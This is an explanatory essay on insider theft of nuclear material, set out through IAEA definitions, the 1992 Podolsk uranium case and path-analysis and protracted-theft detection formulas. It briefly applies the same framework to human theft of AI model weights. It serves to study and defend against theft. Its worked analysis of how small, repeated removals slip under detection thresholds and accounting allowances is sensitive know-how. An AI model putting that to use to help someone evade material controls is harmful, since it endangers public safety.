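# Abrupt and protracted theft by insiders, from nuclear material to AI model weights

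## Two kinds of theft and the systems that guard against them

Nuclear security specialists distinguish between abrupt theft, in which the thief takes everything he wants at once, and protracted theft, in which he returns repeatedly over weeks or months and takes a little each time until he has a useful amount. Fences, sensors and armed guards work best against abrupt theft. To guard against protracted theft, plants depend heavily on weighing material and keeping records, which is slower and never perfectly exact. The same distinction applies to a much newer target, the files that hold a trained AI model, since an insider or an intruder could copy them all at once or a little at a time.

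Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and advises states on how to secure it. The central document is the IAEA's non-binding guidance, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, published in 2020 as number 8-G (Rev. 1) in its Nuclear Security Series.

### Guards and ledgers

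Physical protection consists of the barriers, sensors, searches and guards that detect, delay and stop a theft in progress. It reacts to events, such as someone opening a door at the wrong hour, cutting a fence, or carrying uranium through a portal monitor (a radiation detector in a doorway), and if no event trips a sensor, the guards don't respond. Once an alarm sounds, the guards have to stop the thief before the theft is complete, and locks and walls give them more time by slowing the thief down. Designers therefore look for the critical detection point, the last place on the thief's path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time.

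Material control and accounting guards against theft by tracking quantities of nuclear material. Accounting uses records, measurements and inventories to show where the material is and how much there is. The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2019) describes control as the administrative and technical measures that keep anyone from misusing material, or from moving it out of its assigned place without approval and proper accounting. A plant might seal a container, or require two people in the room whenever someone opens it. The IAEA's earlier *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015) focuses on how these measures can counter insiders. Measurements can reveal a theft by someone the guards know and trust, unless the thief is the person recording the measurements.

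Nuclear material accountants calculate the inventory difference, which is the amount in the books minus the amount they measure. It doesn't show when material was taken or who took it, and accountants can calculate it only if someone measures the stock. *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (Mytsykov, 1995), written by an aide to Russia's General Prosecutor, describes a storekeeper at Chelyabinsk-70 who stole 5.5 kilograms of unenriched uranium along with platinum, titanium and tantalum. The store had not taken inventory, so investigators could establish neither a surplus nor a shortage.

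The physical form of the material also strongly affects how easily an insider can steal it unnoticed. In July 1993 two Russian sailors stole two fresh fuel rods from a naval store at Murmansk. The rods held about 1.8 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains at least 20 percent of the isotope U-235, the level at which uranium becomes usable in weapons. According to a 2002 report on nuclear smuggling by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, security officers discovered the loss and caught the men before the rods left the area. Staff can find a missing rod by counting, but missing powder is harder to detect because powder has to be weighed, every weighing has some error, and some of the powder always ends up in the pipes and ducts. *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan’s Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (Bunn, 2017) notes that nearly all the stolen weapons-usable material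 that authorities have seized appears to have come from plants that process HEU or plutonium in bulk, and that insiders can take small amounts unnoticed much more easily when the material is a powder or a liquid.

### Who counts as an insider

The IAEA defines an insider as a person with authorized access to nuclear material, to the facilities and activities around it, or to sensitive information, who could commit or help with a criminal or intentional unauthorized act. Because of the word "could", the definition covers everyone with access, including vendors, contractors and visiting inspectors. Remote access to a computer network also counts. An insider who uses the position to do harm is an "insider adversary".

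An insider has at least one of three advantages over an outsider. Access is the right to be near the material, equipment or computer systems that the job requires. Authority is the right to carry out operations and sometimes to give orders to others. Knowledge may range from a rough idea of the building to an expert grasp of how the alarms and accounts work. One of these can be enough. The guide gives the example of a manager at headquarters who seldom visits the plant but can issue a counterfeit delivery order and have the material sent out. An insider with all three has more time than a burglar usually does, and can pick the weakest target and the best moment, and spread the theft over months.

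The IAEA then sorts insider adversaries by what they are prepared to do. A passive insider only supplies information, and would probably drop out if the risk of being identified became high. Bunn recounts that in 2007 armed intruders at Pelindaba, a South African site with hundreds of kilograms of HEU, got through a 10,000-volt fence, disabled the intrusion detection system and shot a worker in the emergency control centre. South African officials believe insiders had supplied them with information. An active, non-violent insider acts by stealth or deceit, whether he carries out the theft himself or just opens a door for others. Bunn's example is the Belgian reactor Doel-4, where in 2014 an insider opened a locked valve, which drained the turbine's lubricant and shut the plant for months. An active, violent insider is also willing to use force against staff. Guards are the obvious worry because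 they carry weapons and know the defences. In one database that Bunn cites, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

The IAEA puts people who help without knowing it, for example by clicking a link in a forged email, in a separate category called unwitting insiders. Bunn counts them as passive insiders.

According to the IAEA guide, an active, non-violent insider may attempt abrupt or protracted theft, and might risk detection but would probably not risk identification. This distinction matters for protracted theft because a shortfall in the accounts shows that material is missing, but not who took it or whether anyone did.

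Guards have a poor record against insiders. Bunn observes that no known theft of plutonium or HEU brought the response force into action before the thief had finished. This is partly a selection effect, because thefts stopped in time are recorded as attempts. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) lists one such attempt, by a group of workers in Russia's Chelyabinsk region who tried to take 18.5 kilograms of HEU in 1998. Even in that case, the Federal Security Service, not the guards, reported stopping them.

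### Abrupt and protracted theft

Paragraph 3.4 of the IAEA guide defines abrupt theft as the unauthorized removal, during a single act, of a target or of a significant quantity of nuclear material. It defines protracted theft as the "repeated unauthorized removal of potentially small quantities of nuclear material", from one location or from several. The two differ in the number of acts. The quantities in a protracted theft are only "potentially" small, so repeated removals of large amounts would still fall under the second definition. According to paragraph 3.5, a thief keeps the quantities small to stay within the detection limits of both the accounting system and physical protection.

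*Insider Threats*, a handbook of cases from King's College London (Hobbs and Moran, 2015), gives a clear example of abrupt theft. David Learned Dale was a temporary contractor at General Electric's fuel plant in Wilmington, in the United States. On Friday 26 January 1979 he drove in at 10.50 pm, took two five-gallon cans of low-enriched uranium dioxide and left just before midnight. On Monday the plant manager found an extortion letter under his door that quoted the cans' serial numbers, and when he went to look, the cans were gone. An abrupt theft can also go unnoticed for a whole weekend, but this one was easy to confirm by looking for the cans once someone had a reason to check.

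Three situations put more strain on the definitions.

An employee might move a few grams at a time to a hiding place inside the plant, then carry everything out in one evening. The IAEA treats this as protracted theft, with a removal from the site that may be abrupt. This classification works only if "removal" covers taking material from where it belongs as well as taking it past the gate. The plant's accountants face the same series of small losses as if the employee had taken each portion home, but the guards at the gate have only one chance to find a single large parcel. If a stocktaking reveals the loss before that evening, the plant can still recover the material.

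States sort nuclear material into Categories I to III according to how attractive it is to a thief and how much harm it could do in a nuclear explosive, and they protect the higher categories more heavily. A thief who steals often enough from a lightly guarded store can end up with an amount equivalent to a higher category. This is protracted theft because he acts repeatedly, and it would be abrupt if he emptied the store in one night, whatever the category. The category matters in practice because the plant sets its level of protection by what is in the room, while the danger depends on the total the thief has taken. He can accumulate that total without touching anything the plant guards closely. The guide tells operators to consider this when they list their targets.

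Thefts of small amounts from several locations are easier to classify, because the definition mentions them explicitly. They belong there because, if each store balances its own books, every loss may be smaller than that store's measurement error, and only someone who adds the stores together has a chance of noticing. However, paragraph 3.4 does not settle where one act ends and the next begins. A man who takes a little from each of five rooms in one night has also taken small quantities from multiple locations. Treating this as abrupt theft seems more sensible, since the guards face one intrusion and one exit, but the accountants would see five small discrepancies, just as they would after a slow theft.

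### Leonid Smirnov, Podolsk, 1992

The standard example of protracted theft happened at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, about 40 kilometres from Moscow, where researchers worked on experimental reactors that ran on HEU. According to Hobbs and Moran, Leonid Smirnov weighed the uranium there, kept the accounts of it and dispensed it to the research teams. They say he joined in the mid-1970s and had worked at Luch for more than 25 years, but both cannot be true as of 1992. Nobody disputes that he was a trusted, long-serving employee, and the prosecutor's aide Mytsykov writes that he knew the process thoroughly.

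Smirnov told his story in a 1996 interview on Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov* page, which gets his first name wrong. After the 1992 reforms, prices rose faster than his salary. He read in a newspaper about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium and realized he could do the same. He had no buyer, but he hoped to get about 500 dollars, two years' pay, to buy a refrigerator and a gas stove and have his flat renovated.

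From May to September, when colleagues were out smoking or he was otherwise alone, he filled a 50-gram glass vial, of the type the laboratory used for samples, with uranium powder enriched to 90 percent. The full vial held about 60 grams. He took it home at the end of the shift and emptied it into a jar on his balcony. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched bags. The only radiation counters on the premises were for workers to check their own hands. Hobbs and Moran estimate that he did this 25 to 30 times in three and a half months.

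The investigators found 1,538 grams. Mytsykov, who worked from the prosecutors' material, reports over 1.5 kilograms in lots of 50 to 70 grams, and GAO, which drew on data from the IAEA and the US Department of Energy, reports 1.5 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment. These figures agree, though they may well all come from one weighing by the Russian police. The total also fits the estimated number of removals, since twenty-five vials of 60 grams make 1,500 grams and thirty make 1,800. Smirnov says he sometimes took two vials at once, but he cannot have done so often unless the estimate counts vials rather than trips.

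The accounts contained no sign of the theft because Luch had an allowance for "irretrievable losses", which Smirnov put at around 3 percent. Handling uranium powder always loses some through spills and residues, but by working neatly and gathering up everything he could, he kept the real losses well below the allowance. He then took about 1 percent a month for himself. The real and stolen losses together stayed under the limit, so the books recorded both as ordinary losses. "I weighed it myself and accounted for it myself," he told Frontline.

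If 1,538 grams was 1 percent of the flow over three and a half months, then by his figures roughly 44 kilograms went through his hands each month. The 3 percent loss allowed in the books was therefore about 1.3 kilograms a month, nearly as much as he stole in the entire summer.

The 3 percent is harder to confirm than the total and is best treated as Smirnov's informed recollection. Hobbs and Moran repeat it, as does Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, but both accounts seem to rely on Smirnov's own word. He was not entirely consistent about the figure, and in PBS's *Leonid Smirnov* (2003) he describes it as the share one could take unnoticed. Mytsykov gives no percentage for Luch, but he supports the mechanism from the official side. He says that Smirnov took technological surplus that nobody had accounted for, and that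 a 1994 review found that Luch measured its enriched uranium only at the end of the whole process. For comparison, he puts the normal loss at Mayak, a much larger Russian plant, at 0.08 to 0.85 percent. An allowance of 3 percent would be about three and a half times the top of that range.

Camp also writes that the 1.5 kilograms represented only 1 percent of the facility's material. This is consistent with the figure of 1 percent a month if Camp means the material that passed through during those three and a half months, about 150 kilograms, since someone who takes 1 percent of each month's flow takes 1 percent of the total flow. If Camp means Luch's entire stock, the two statements conflict, and the interview is the better source.

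Neither system ended the theft. Smirnov stopped because he had reached his goal quantity, the total a thief needs for the theft to serve its purpose. He had taken his figure from the newspaper and exceeded it by about 300 grams. He was also increasingly nervous and wanted the material out of his flat. He packed it in a travel bag and went to Podolsk station on 9 October 1992 (the date given in Ewell's 1998 *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995*), meaning to leave it in a baggage locker in Moscow while he looked for a buyer. On the platform he met some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from the factory where they worked, and the police detained him along with them. When they turned to his bag, he told them what was in it because he feared they would open the containers and spill the powder.

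In GAO's slightly different version, the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. That version may come from the three containers he had taken from the plant, according to Mytsykov. Potter and Sokova write that he was caught by chance during an unrelated investigation. In March 1993 a court sentenced him to three years' probation, though PBS alone reports that he served two years.

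In the IAEA's terms, Smirnov was an active, non-violent insider with all three advantages: access to the powder, authority over its records, and knowledge of how much the process normally lost. Camp thinks that a two-person rule, stronger physical security and a better security culture would probably have exposed or prevented the theft. The two-person rule looks like the most useful of these, since it would have put a witness at both the box of powder and the scale. Searches at the gate depend on the guards who carry them out. Mytsykov reports that in a prearranged test at a plant in Arzamas-16, the sentries let through one in every two or three people who were carrying material out.

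### Model weights

An AI developer has to protect the weights of its trained models. A model consists mainly of these learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how it turns an input into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. At one byte per number, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk. The files are kept in the developer's storage and in the memory of the servers that answer users' requests, often in a cloud company's data centres, so there may be many legitimate copies at any moment. Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of data out of a protected system, and a thief can exfiltrate weights abruptly or protractedly. The IAEA definition of an insider applies with little change because it already covers sensitive information and remote access. Insiders at an AI developer include researchers who load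 the weights for experiments, engineers who run the training and serving machines, system administrators, contractors, and cloud company technicians who can reach the hardware. Under this definition, a hacker who logs in with an engineer's stolen password is an outsider, even though he has all of the engineer's access. If he tricked the engineer into giving the password away, the engineer is an unwitting insider.

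## Timely detection and why it assumes a single event

Engineers who design physical protection use path analysis to assess whether an alarm would come early enough for the guards to stop a thief. The method is aimed mainly at outsiders. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), written for an international training course, defines a path as an ordered series of actions that ends in theft or sabotage if the adversary completes it.

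### Layers, delays and sensors

The analyst first draws the plant as a set of nested areas: the world outside the fence, the grounds, the protected area, the building, the room, and the vault or cage that holds the material. A protective layer separates each area from the next, and each layer has several ways through it, such as a gate, a door, a wall or a duct. The analyst assigns each way through a probability that sensors or people there will detect someone using it, and a number of seconds that it will delay that person.

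A thief takes one way through each layer, and a typical plant offers hundreds of combinations. He also has to get out. If he can leave by any of the routes in, the number of paths in and out is the square of the number of routes, so twenty routes make four hundred paths. If the plant sets the stricter goal of catching him before he removes the material from its place, only the route in matters. The course rates the whole plant by its weakest path, on the assumption that a thief looking for weak spots will find it.

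Neither the total delay nor the probability of detection is enough by itself. The total delay along a path is worth knowing because the guards can't arrive in time if it is shorter than their response time. But a wall that takes ten minutes to cut through doesn't help if nobody knows that someone is cutting it. A sensor at the last door may be nearly certain to detect the thief, but he will still be gone when the guards arrive.

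The analyst therefore works backwards from the end of the theft, adding up the delays until their sum exceeds the response time. The last sensor before that point is the critical detection point. Sensors up to and including it count, and the analyst ignores all the later ones. If the sensors that count have detection probabilities p₁ to pₖ, then

probability of timely detection = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

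Each bracket is the probability that one sensor misses the thief. Multiplying the brackets gives the probability that every sensor misses him, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability that at least one detects him in time.

The response time runs from when the sensor trips to when the guards arrive. It includes the time an operator needs to look at the alarm, decide that it is real and call the guards. An alarm that the operator dismisses counts as a miss, even if the sensor worked.

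Sandia National Laboratories calls the result the probability of interruption, which is the chance that enough guards reach the thief before he finishes. The probability of neutralization is the chance that they then overcome him. The course multiplies the two to rate a path, although its own slides call this shortcut "now-discredited" and say that analysts today would simulate the attack in detail instead.

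### A worked example

Suppose the guards need 300 seconds to respond, and the thief has to pass four sensors.

| Sensor | Time the thief still needs | Detection probability | Outcome if this sensor raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 seconds | 0.5 | Guards arrive with 180 seconds to spare |
| 2 | 360 seconds | 0.7 | Guards arrive with 60 seconds to spare |
| 3 | 200 seconds | 0.9 | Guards arrive 100 seconds late |
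| 4 | 60 seconds | 0.9 | Guards arrive 240 seconds late |

The probability that at least one of the four sensors detects him is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 0.9985. Sensor 2 is the critical detection point, so only the first two sensors count towards timely detection, which has a probability of 1 − (0.5 × 0.3), or 0.85. In about 15 attempts out of 100, the plant would detect the theft in progress but too late to stop it.

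The two best sensors detect the thief too late for responders to stop the theft. Replacing sensor 4 with a perfect one would therefore leave the probability of timely detection at 0.85. A stronger barrier after sensor 3 that delayed the thief by another 101 seconds would give responders enough time to act on that sensor's alarm, raising the probability to 0.985.

The course's example, an attack on a pump, works the same way. The guards need 120 seconds to respond, and the probability of timely detection is 0.64, although the loss of the pump is certain to be noticed. Three upgrades together raise that probability to 0.9973: a better sensor on the outer door, a response time of 40 seconds, and 30 more seconds of delay at the pump. By the same arithmetic, either the added delay or the faster response alone would raise it to 0.89, because each allows one more sensor to detect the attack while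 the guards still have time to respond.

The result moves in jumps, so a small error can change it sharply. If the guards in the four-sensor example took 361 seconds instead of 300, sensor 2 would no longer count and timely detection would fall from 0.85 to 0.5. If they were that slow one time in five, the average would be 0.78. EASI, an early and widely taught program for these calculations, accepts a spread of values for each time. *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design Using a Multi-Path Analysis* objects that EASI nevertheless reports no uncertainty for its answer, and that it fixes the critical detection point at the same layer for every attack. When *Stochastic Multi-Path Vulnerability Assessment* let the point shift with randomly drawn inputs, the probability of interruption varied more widely than with a fixed point. The presence of an insider and the variability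 of the response force stood out among the factors that affected the result.

Durán (2010) points out in *Probabilistic Basis and Assessment Methodology for Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Materials* that the formula also treats each sensor as independent of the others. If two sensors tend to miss the same people, the formula overstates how much the second one adds. Two checkpoints may both miss an insider, for example, because the insider has a valid badge. In the extreme case, where sensor 1 never catches anyone whom sensor 2 misses, the probability of timely detection in the example is only 0.7.

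### What the timeline takes for granted

Apart from independence, the calculation rests on five premises about the theft:

- The theft is one continuous sequence, so a single clock runs from the first alarm to the escape.
- The analyst knows the order of the steps.
- Delay follows detection, meaning that the thief still has barriers to get through after the alarm.
- Someone recognizes the alarm as a theft.
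- The responders can reach the thief and interrupt him.

A burglar satisfies all five fairly well. He must cross the fence before he can reach the vault, he has no innocent reason to be at either, and once the alarm sounds, he and the guards race each other. Sandia National Laboratories' *Developing Vulnerable Paths and Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), part of a separate course on insiders, calls this the classical "foot race" of physical protection.

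Timely detection fits insiders less well. Paragraph 5.12 of the IAEA guide tells operators to list the actions an insider would need to take and the protective measures he could meet, but warns that a path or timeline "may or may not be relevant", because an insider can spread his actions over a long period and need not follow a predictable sequence. Durán writes more bluntly that detection and delay timelines are "not as relevant" for insiders, who can choose when to act and often attack in separate stages. She accepts ordinary path analysis for an insider who is willing to use force, since he behaves much like an intruder once he starts. For other insiders, analysts use variations on it, often with ratings of low, medium and high in place of measured probabilities.

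The IAEA's hedge seems about right, because how much of the timeline survives depends on whether the insider steals once or many times.

### An insider who steals once

An insider who takes everything at once undermines the premise that delay follows detection more than he undermines any other premise. His badge opens the doors, so the outer layers neither detect nor delay him. The first thing he does that anyone could object to is touch the material, and by then he has completed most of the path.

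Suppose the insider is authorized to open the doors guarded by the first two sensors in the example. Their detection probability drops to zero, and only sensors 3 and 4 can catch him, with 200 and 60 seconds left. The probability of detecting him somewhere is still 0.99, but the probability of detecting him in time is zero. Testing the sensors one by one would not reveal this problem.

David Dale's theft at Wilmington was worse than this, because nobody noticed it all weekend. But the sailors at Murmansk still had some distance to travel when officers discovered the loss, so responders can still have a chance to catch an insider after an abrupt theft, even though they start late.

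The order of the steps is also less certain. An insider can tamper with an alarm or falsify a record weeks before he takes anything. Sandia National Laboratories leaves authorized and undetected actions out of the timing and starts it at the first act that someone detects. This is sensible, but it means the analyst has to decide which of an employee's ordinary-looking actions could alert anyone.

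Recognizing the alarm becomes harder too. Say the 0.7 at sensor 2 comes from a device that trips seven times in eight and an operator who judges the alarm correctly four times in five. If the person on the screen is a familiar colleague, even one with no authority to be there, and the operator takes the alarm seriously only one time in five, the 0.7 falls to 0.175. Timely detection then falls from 0.85 to 0.59, although the device at sensor 2 trips as often as before and sensor 1 works just as well.

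The guards also need to know where to go. Everyone available goes to the target when the thief is an intruder, but that may be a mistake with an insider, who may already be walking out, in which case covering the exits would work better. The insider course raises the question of how the guards would know which kind of alarm they are answering but does not answer it. In one of its examples, the response takes 140 to 380 seconds, depending largely on how quickly a co-worker realizes what he has seen and alerts the guards. The probability of interruption is high at 140 seconds and zero at 380.

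But interrupting an insider can be easier than interrupting a burglar. A co-worker at the next bench needs almost no time to respond if he has been trained to speak up. The IAEA counts a non-violent insider as neutralized once he is identified. Durán therefore sets the probability of neutralization to 1, which makes the effectiveness of the protection equal to the probability of detection. This is a fair approximation when a colleague sees the theft happening, but it overstates effectiveness if the detection comes after the material has left the site or reveals a loss without identifying anyone.

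### An insider who keeps coming back

Protracted theft violates the premise of one continuous sequence. The insider course gives it a separate, discontinuous timeline that may span months, with a new chance of detection at each act. The time between acts does not count as delay in the formula, because the thief is at home or doing his job, with no barrier slowing him and no guards on their way.

Treating such a theft as a single timeline gives a misleadingly reassuring answer. Leonid Smirnov took about three and a half months to collect his uranium at Podolsk. With a response time of a few minutes, the critical detection point would fall somewhere on his last trip, and every earlier alarm would count as timely. In a sense this is correct, since the police could have stopped him at any point in the summer. But the formula combines detection probabilities as if every alarm would set off a response,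 and a suspicion in June doesn't help the plant if staff explain it away and forget it by July. According to the course, the chances of detection at separate acts may not complement one another as they do in a continuous theft.

Protracted theft also has no fixed order of steps. The thief can take material from one room this week and from another next month, skip a month, or stop for good. The analyst doesn't know how many acts there will be, and the rest of the analysis depends on that number.

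Detection probabilities also depend on how much the thief is carrying. A radiation monitor that reliably detects a kilogram may miss a few grams, so an analyst who applies a detection probability from a study of abrupt theft to protracted theft will overestimate the chance of detection at the exit. The thief can choose how much to carry after learning what the monitor detects.

An alarm is even harder to recognize in a protracted theft than in an abrupt one. An employee carrying a large container out of a vault at night needs an explanation, but staff can attribute a shortfall of a few grams of powder to the losses the plant already allows for. Even a genuine alarm will usually go first to an accountant or supervisor, who is more likely to order another weighing than to call the guards.

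When an insider steals material in small portions, the guards may have nobody to interrupt. If the evidence turns up the next morning, that week's portion has already left the site. The useful response is an investigation, a search or a change of shift, and none of these has a response time that can be compared with the seconds a thief needs to open a door.

### Treating each removal as its own theft

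A defender of path analysis can reply that this matters little, because each small removal is itself a short abrupt theft. The thief still has to reach the material, take some and get it out, and each visit has its own layers, sensors and delays. The analyst can apply the usual method to each kind of visit the thief might make.

Course material from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, analyses protracted theft by applying abrupt-theft techniques to each acquisition and each exit, then combining the results with the chance that the accounts reveal the loss. The Sandia National Laboratories insider course teaches a version called segmented analysis. The IAEA agrees that measures against protracted theft may be evaluated in the same way as those against abrupt theft, as long as the evaluation also covers the added obstacles the thief faces, such as periodic inventories,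 record checks and the higher chance of being caught when repeating the theft.

The reply is sound, and applying it at Podolsk would have exposed the weakness. Smirnov met no effective check when he carried the powder to his flat, so path analysis of a single trip would have put the probability of detection near zero at every layer. An analyst could have seen this without any theory of protracted theft, just by considering a theft of 60 grams instead of a kilogram.

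But the reply leaves out the running total of what the thief has already taken. Path analysis evaluates each visit separately, so if he passes the same sensors on the twentieth visit as on the first, the formula returns the same number. The result is the same whether he has an empty jar at home or has 1,140 grams there and needs one more vial to reach 1,200.

This leads the plant to misjudge how much each visit matters. A plant assessing the theft of a few grams from a lightly guarded area may reasonably accept the risk. The IAEA recommends additional protection where repeated removals could add up to a higher category, even if each removal falls below the threshold for concern.

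The running total also changes which alarms are in time. For the insider whom only the last two sensors could catch, the plant scores zero when judged by a single visit, because the guards always arrive after he has gone. But if he needs ten visits, and sensor 3 detects him on the first and staff identify him correctly, he gets away with a tenth of what he wanted and never comes back. An alarm that comes 100 seconds too late to stop a visit may still come weeks before the theft is complete. Scoring each visit separately therefore underrates a plant that follows up its late alarms, because it scores no better than a plant that ignores them.

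How much an insider has already collected also affects what the guards have to be ready for. Sandia National Laboratories assumes that an insider who has not yet collected his goal quantity will give up once someone identifies him, so detection alone is the measure of success. Once he has the full amount and is leaving with it, Sandia assumes that he may turn violent and that an armed response is necessary. This applies especially to a thief who hides his portions inside the plant, since his final exit is a race against the guards and ordinary path analysis fits it well. To know whether a given exit is the final one, the analyst has to know how much the thief has already hidden.

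ASSESS, a US program for rating plants, had the same gap. *Evaluating safeguards effectiveness against protracted theft of special nuclear material by insiders* describes it at a stage when its insider module covered only the timely detection of abrupt theft by a single non-violent insider. One problem in extending the module was whether a safeguard works as well the second time as the first, since a guard may grow suspicious of someone who keeps returning or may get used to him. By 1992 a Department of Energy order required plants to evaluate themselves against protracted theft too. *New Protracted Insider Module of ASSESS* (1992) adds material accounting to the calculation alongside physical security and material control. Durán later built recurring accounting checks into the path itself, and both approaches depend on accounts that the thief doesn't control.

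## Whether dividing a theft into small acts helps the thief

According to the IAEA guide, a thief who divides a theft into small acts can keep the amounts within detection limits (paragraph 3.5). But the guide also tells evaluators to consider "the increased probability of detection when the same action is repeated multiple times" (paragraph 5.19).

Paragraphs 3.5 and 5.19 can both be true because they make different comparisons. Twenty thefts of 250 grams are riskier than one, unless the risk of each is exactly zero (paragraph 5.19). One theft of 250 grams is less likely to set off an alarm than one theft of a kilogram (paragraph 3.5). But a thief who needs 5 kilograms has to compare twenty thefts of 250 grams with five thefts of a kilogram, and neither paragraph shows which is riskier. Halving the portion doubles the number of thefts, so, roughly speaking, it reduces his total risk only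 if it cuts the risk of each theft by more than half.

### The combined formula

A training module, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Protracted Theft Analysis*, puts all the chances of catching a slow thief into one formula:

P = 1 − (1 − Pa)ⁿ × (1 − Pi)ⁱ × (1 − Pe)ᵐ

P is the probability that the plant detects the theft at least once. The formula has the same structure as the one for path analysis.

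Pa is the probability of detecting one acquisition, which is the act of taking material from its proper place. Badge readers and the two-person rule work at this stage. If the thief makes n acquisitions, the chance that they all go undetected is (1 − Pa)ⁿ.

Pi is the probability that the accounts reveal the loss in one balance period, which is the interval between two inventories. The number of periods that end during the theft is i. Besides inventories, the module counts transfer checks and process calls, in which staff ask for an item and may find it missing. The module allows one day for each acquisition, so twenty acquisitions take four times as long as five, which gives these checks more chances to detect the loss. Measurement error limits how large Pi can be, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory warns that Pi may be small or zero if the insider takes the inventory or keeps the records.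 When Pi is zero, as it was at Podolsk, the middle term equals 1 and drops out of the formula.

Pe is the probability of detecting one exit, and m is the number of exits. m need not equal n, since a thief can hide his portions inside the plant and leave once with everything. Twenty exits with a 5 percent chance of detection each carry the same overall risk as one exit with a 64 percent chance. Hiding the material therefore helps him at the gate only if the guards' chance of finding the single large parcel is below 64 percent. While the material is hidden, an inventory may also reveal that it is out of place.

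Suppose a thief takes twenty portions on twenty working days and carries each one home. Staff have a 1 percent chance of noticing each acquisition and a 1 percent chance of noticing each exit, and a weekly inventory has a 10 percent chance of revealing the loss. Then

P = 1 − 0.99²⁰ × 0.9⁴ × 0.99²⁰ = 0.56

Each check has at most a one-in-ten chance of detecting the thief, but together they are more likely than not to detect him. If he conducts the inventory himself, the probability of detection falls to 0.33.

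### Three ways to take five kilograms

Trainees using the module compare three plans for stealing 5 kilograms: five acquisitions of 1,000 grams, ten of 500 grams, or twenty of 250 grams. They fill in the probabilities themselves. The percentages in this table are illustrative and cover only the acquisition term.

| Assumed risk of each acquisition | 5 × 1,000 g | 10 × 500 g | 20 × 250 g |
|---|---|---|---|
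| 5 percent, whatever the size | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| Proportional to size (20, 10 and 5 percent) | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| Proportional to the square of the size (20, 5 and 1.25 percent) | 67% | 40% | 22% |
| Proportional to size, but 0.1 percent below 300 grams | 67% | 65% | 2% |

A constant risk is realistic when the check does not depend on the amount taken. A colleague who returns early from a break sees the thief at the wrong cabinet whether the thief is taking a spoonful or a full can. Under this assumption, dividing the theft nearly triples the thief's risk.

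When the risk of being caught is proportional to the amount taken, dividing the theft hardly matters. Small portions have a slight advantage because the plant needs to catch the thief only once. Five 20 percent chances of catching him add up to 100, but they overlap, since he would sometimes have been caught more than once, and the overall chance is about 67 percent. Dividing the theft further would lower it only to about 63 percent.

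The last two rows describe instruments that lose sensitivity faster than the portion shrinks. In the bottom row, the sensor detects almost nothing below 300 grams, and a thief who knows this can reduce his risk from about two in three to one in fifty by keeping each portion below that threshold. Taking ten portions of 500 grams gives him almost none of this benefit because each portion is above the threshold.

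The risk of detection at 250 grams is 5 percent in the top two rows and 0.1 percent in the bottom row. This difference alone explains why the overall risk is 64 percent in one case and 2 percent in the other. A plant that has tested its sensors only with kilogram samples can't tell which row applies to it.

### Risk per gram

The table follows a general rule. If p(q) is the risk of an act that takes q grams, a thief who wants Q grams in total needs Q/q acts, and

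P = 1 − (1 − p(q))^(Q/q)

For small risks, the exponent makes P depend almost entirely on p(q)/q, the risk per gram, so the effect of dividing the theft further depends on how that ratio changes as q approaches zero. If the ratio also approaches zero, as it does when risk grows with the square of the size, the thief can make his total risk as low as he likes by dividing further. If the ratio settles at a constant, dividing further stops making a difference. If p(q) stays above some positive minimum however small the portion, the risk per gram rises without limit, and a thief who divides too finely will almost certainly fail.

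Even the nearly blind sensor has such a floor, at 0.1 percent per act. The thief's chance of getting through then drops to one half after 693 acts, when each portion would be about 7 grams. The thief could go well beyond twenty acts before facing even odds of being caught, so a floor this low gives the plant little protection in practice.

Real plants usually have both types of check. Suppose each act carries a fixed 1 percent risk that a colleague notices, on top of the risk from the sensor, which grows with the square of the amount taken. The total risk of detection is 69 percent for five acts. It falls to 46 percent for ten and 36 percent for twenty, then rises to 41 percent for forty and 58 percent for eighty. Dividing the theft further helps the thief only until colleagues become a greater danger than the sensor.

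This is why checks that work equally well whatever the amount carried are so useful against slow theft, even when they look weak. Suppose guards at the plant with the nearly blind sensor also hand-search one departing employee in twenty, chosen at random, and always find what he is carrying. A thief who takes twenty small portions in twenty trips then faces a 65 percent total risk of being caught, instead of 2 percent. The same search has only a 5 percent chance of catching a thief who takes everything in one trip, and a plant that judged the search by that figure might well abolish it.

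If guards at Podolsk had randomly searched one person in twenty, they would have had a 72 to 79 percent chance of catching Leonid Smirnov over his estimated 25 to 30 removals. If they had missed what he was carrying in half of their searches, the chance would still have been around 50 percent.

If each removal had carried a 5 percent risk of detection, Smirnov would still have had a 21 to 28 percent chance of getting away with all of them. A run of 25 undetected thefts is therefore weak evidence that security could not detect them, and the near absence of checks is better evidence.

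### When one miss makes the next more likely

The combined formula assumes that repeated visits are independent, just as path analysis assumes that different sensors are. This assumption is doubtful when the same people make the same check each time, since a guard may get used to the thief.

A thief's total risk can depend heavily on whether he meets the same guard each time. Suppose a guard has, on average, a 5 percent chance of noticing each of twenty removals. If the chances are independent, the plant detects the thief 64 percent of the time. Now suppose half of all guards have a 10 percent chance of noticing each removal and the other half never notice anything. The average is still 5 percent, but if the thief meets the same guard every day, his total risk is only 44 percent, because half the time that guard will never catch him. If one guard in twenty always notices and the others never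 do, a thief who always meets the same guard has a 5 percent risk no matter how many removals he makes.

This kind of dependence removes much of the added risk of repetition. With the attentive and inattentive guards, the top row of the table changes from 23, 40 and 64 percent to 20, 33 and 44 percent. It also lets the thief learn from each success. After twenty removals without trouble, the chance that he is facing an attentive guard has dropped from one in two to about one in nine.

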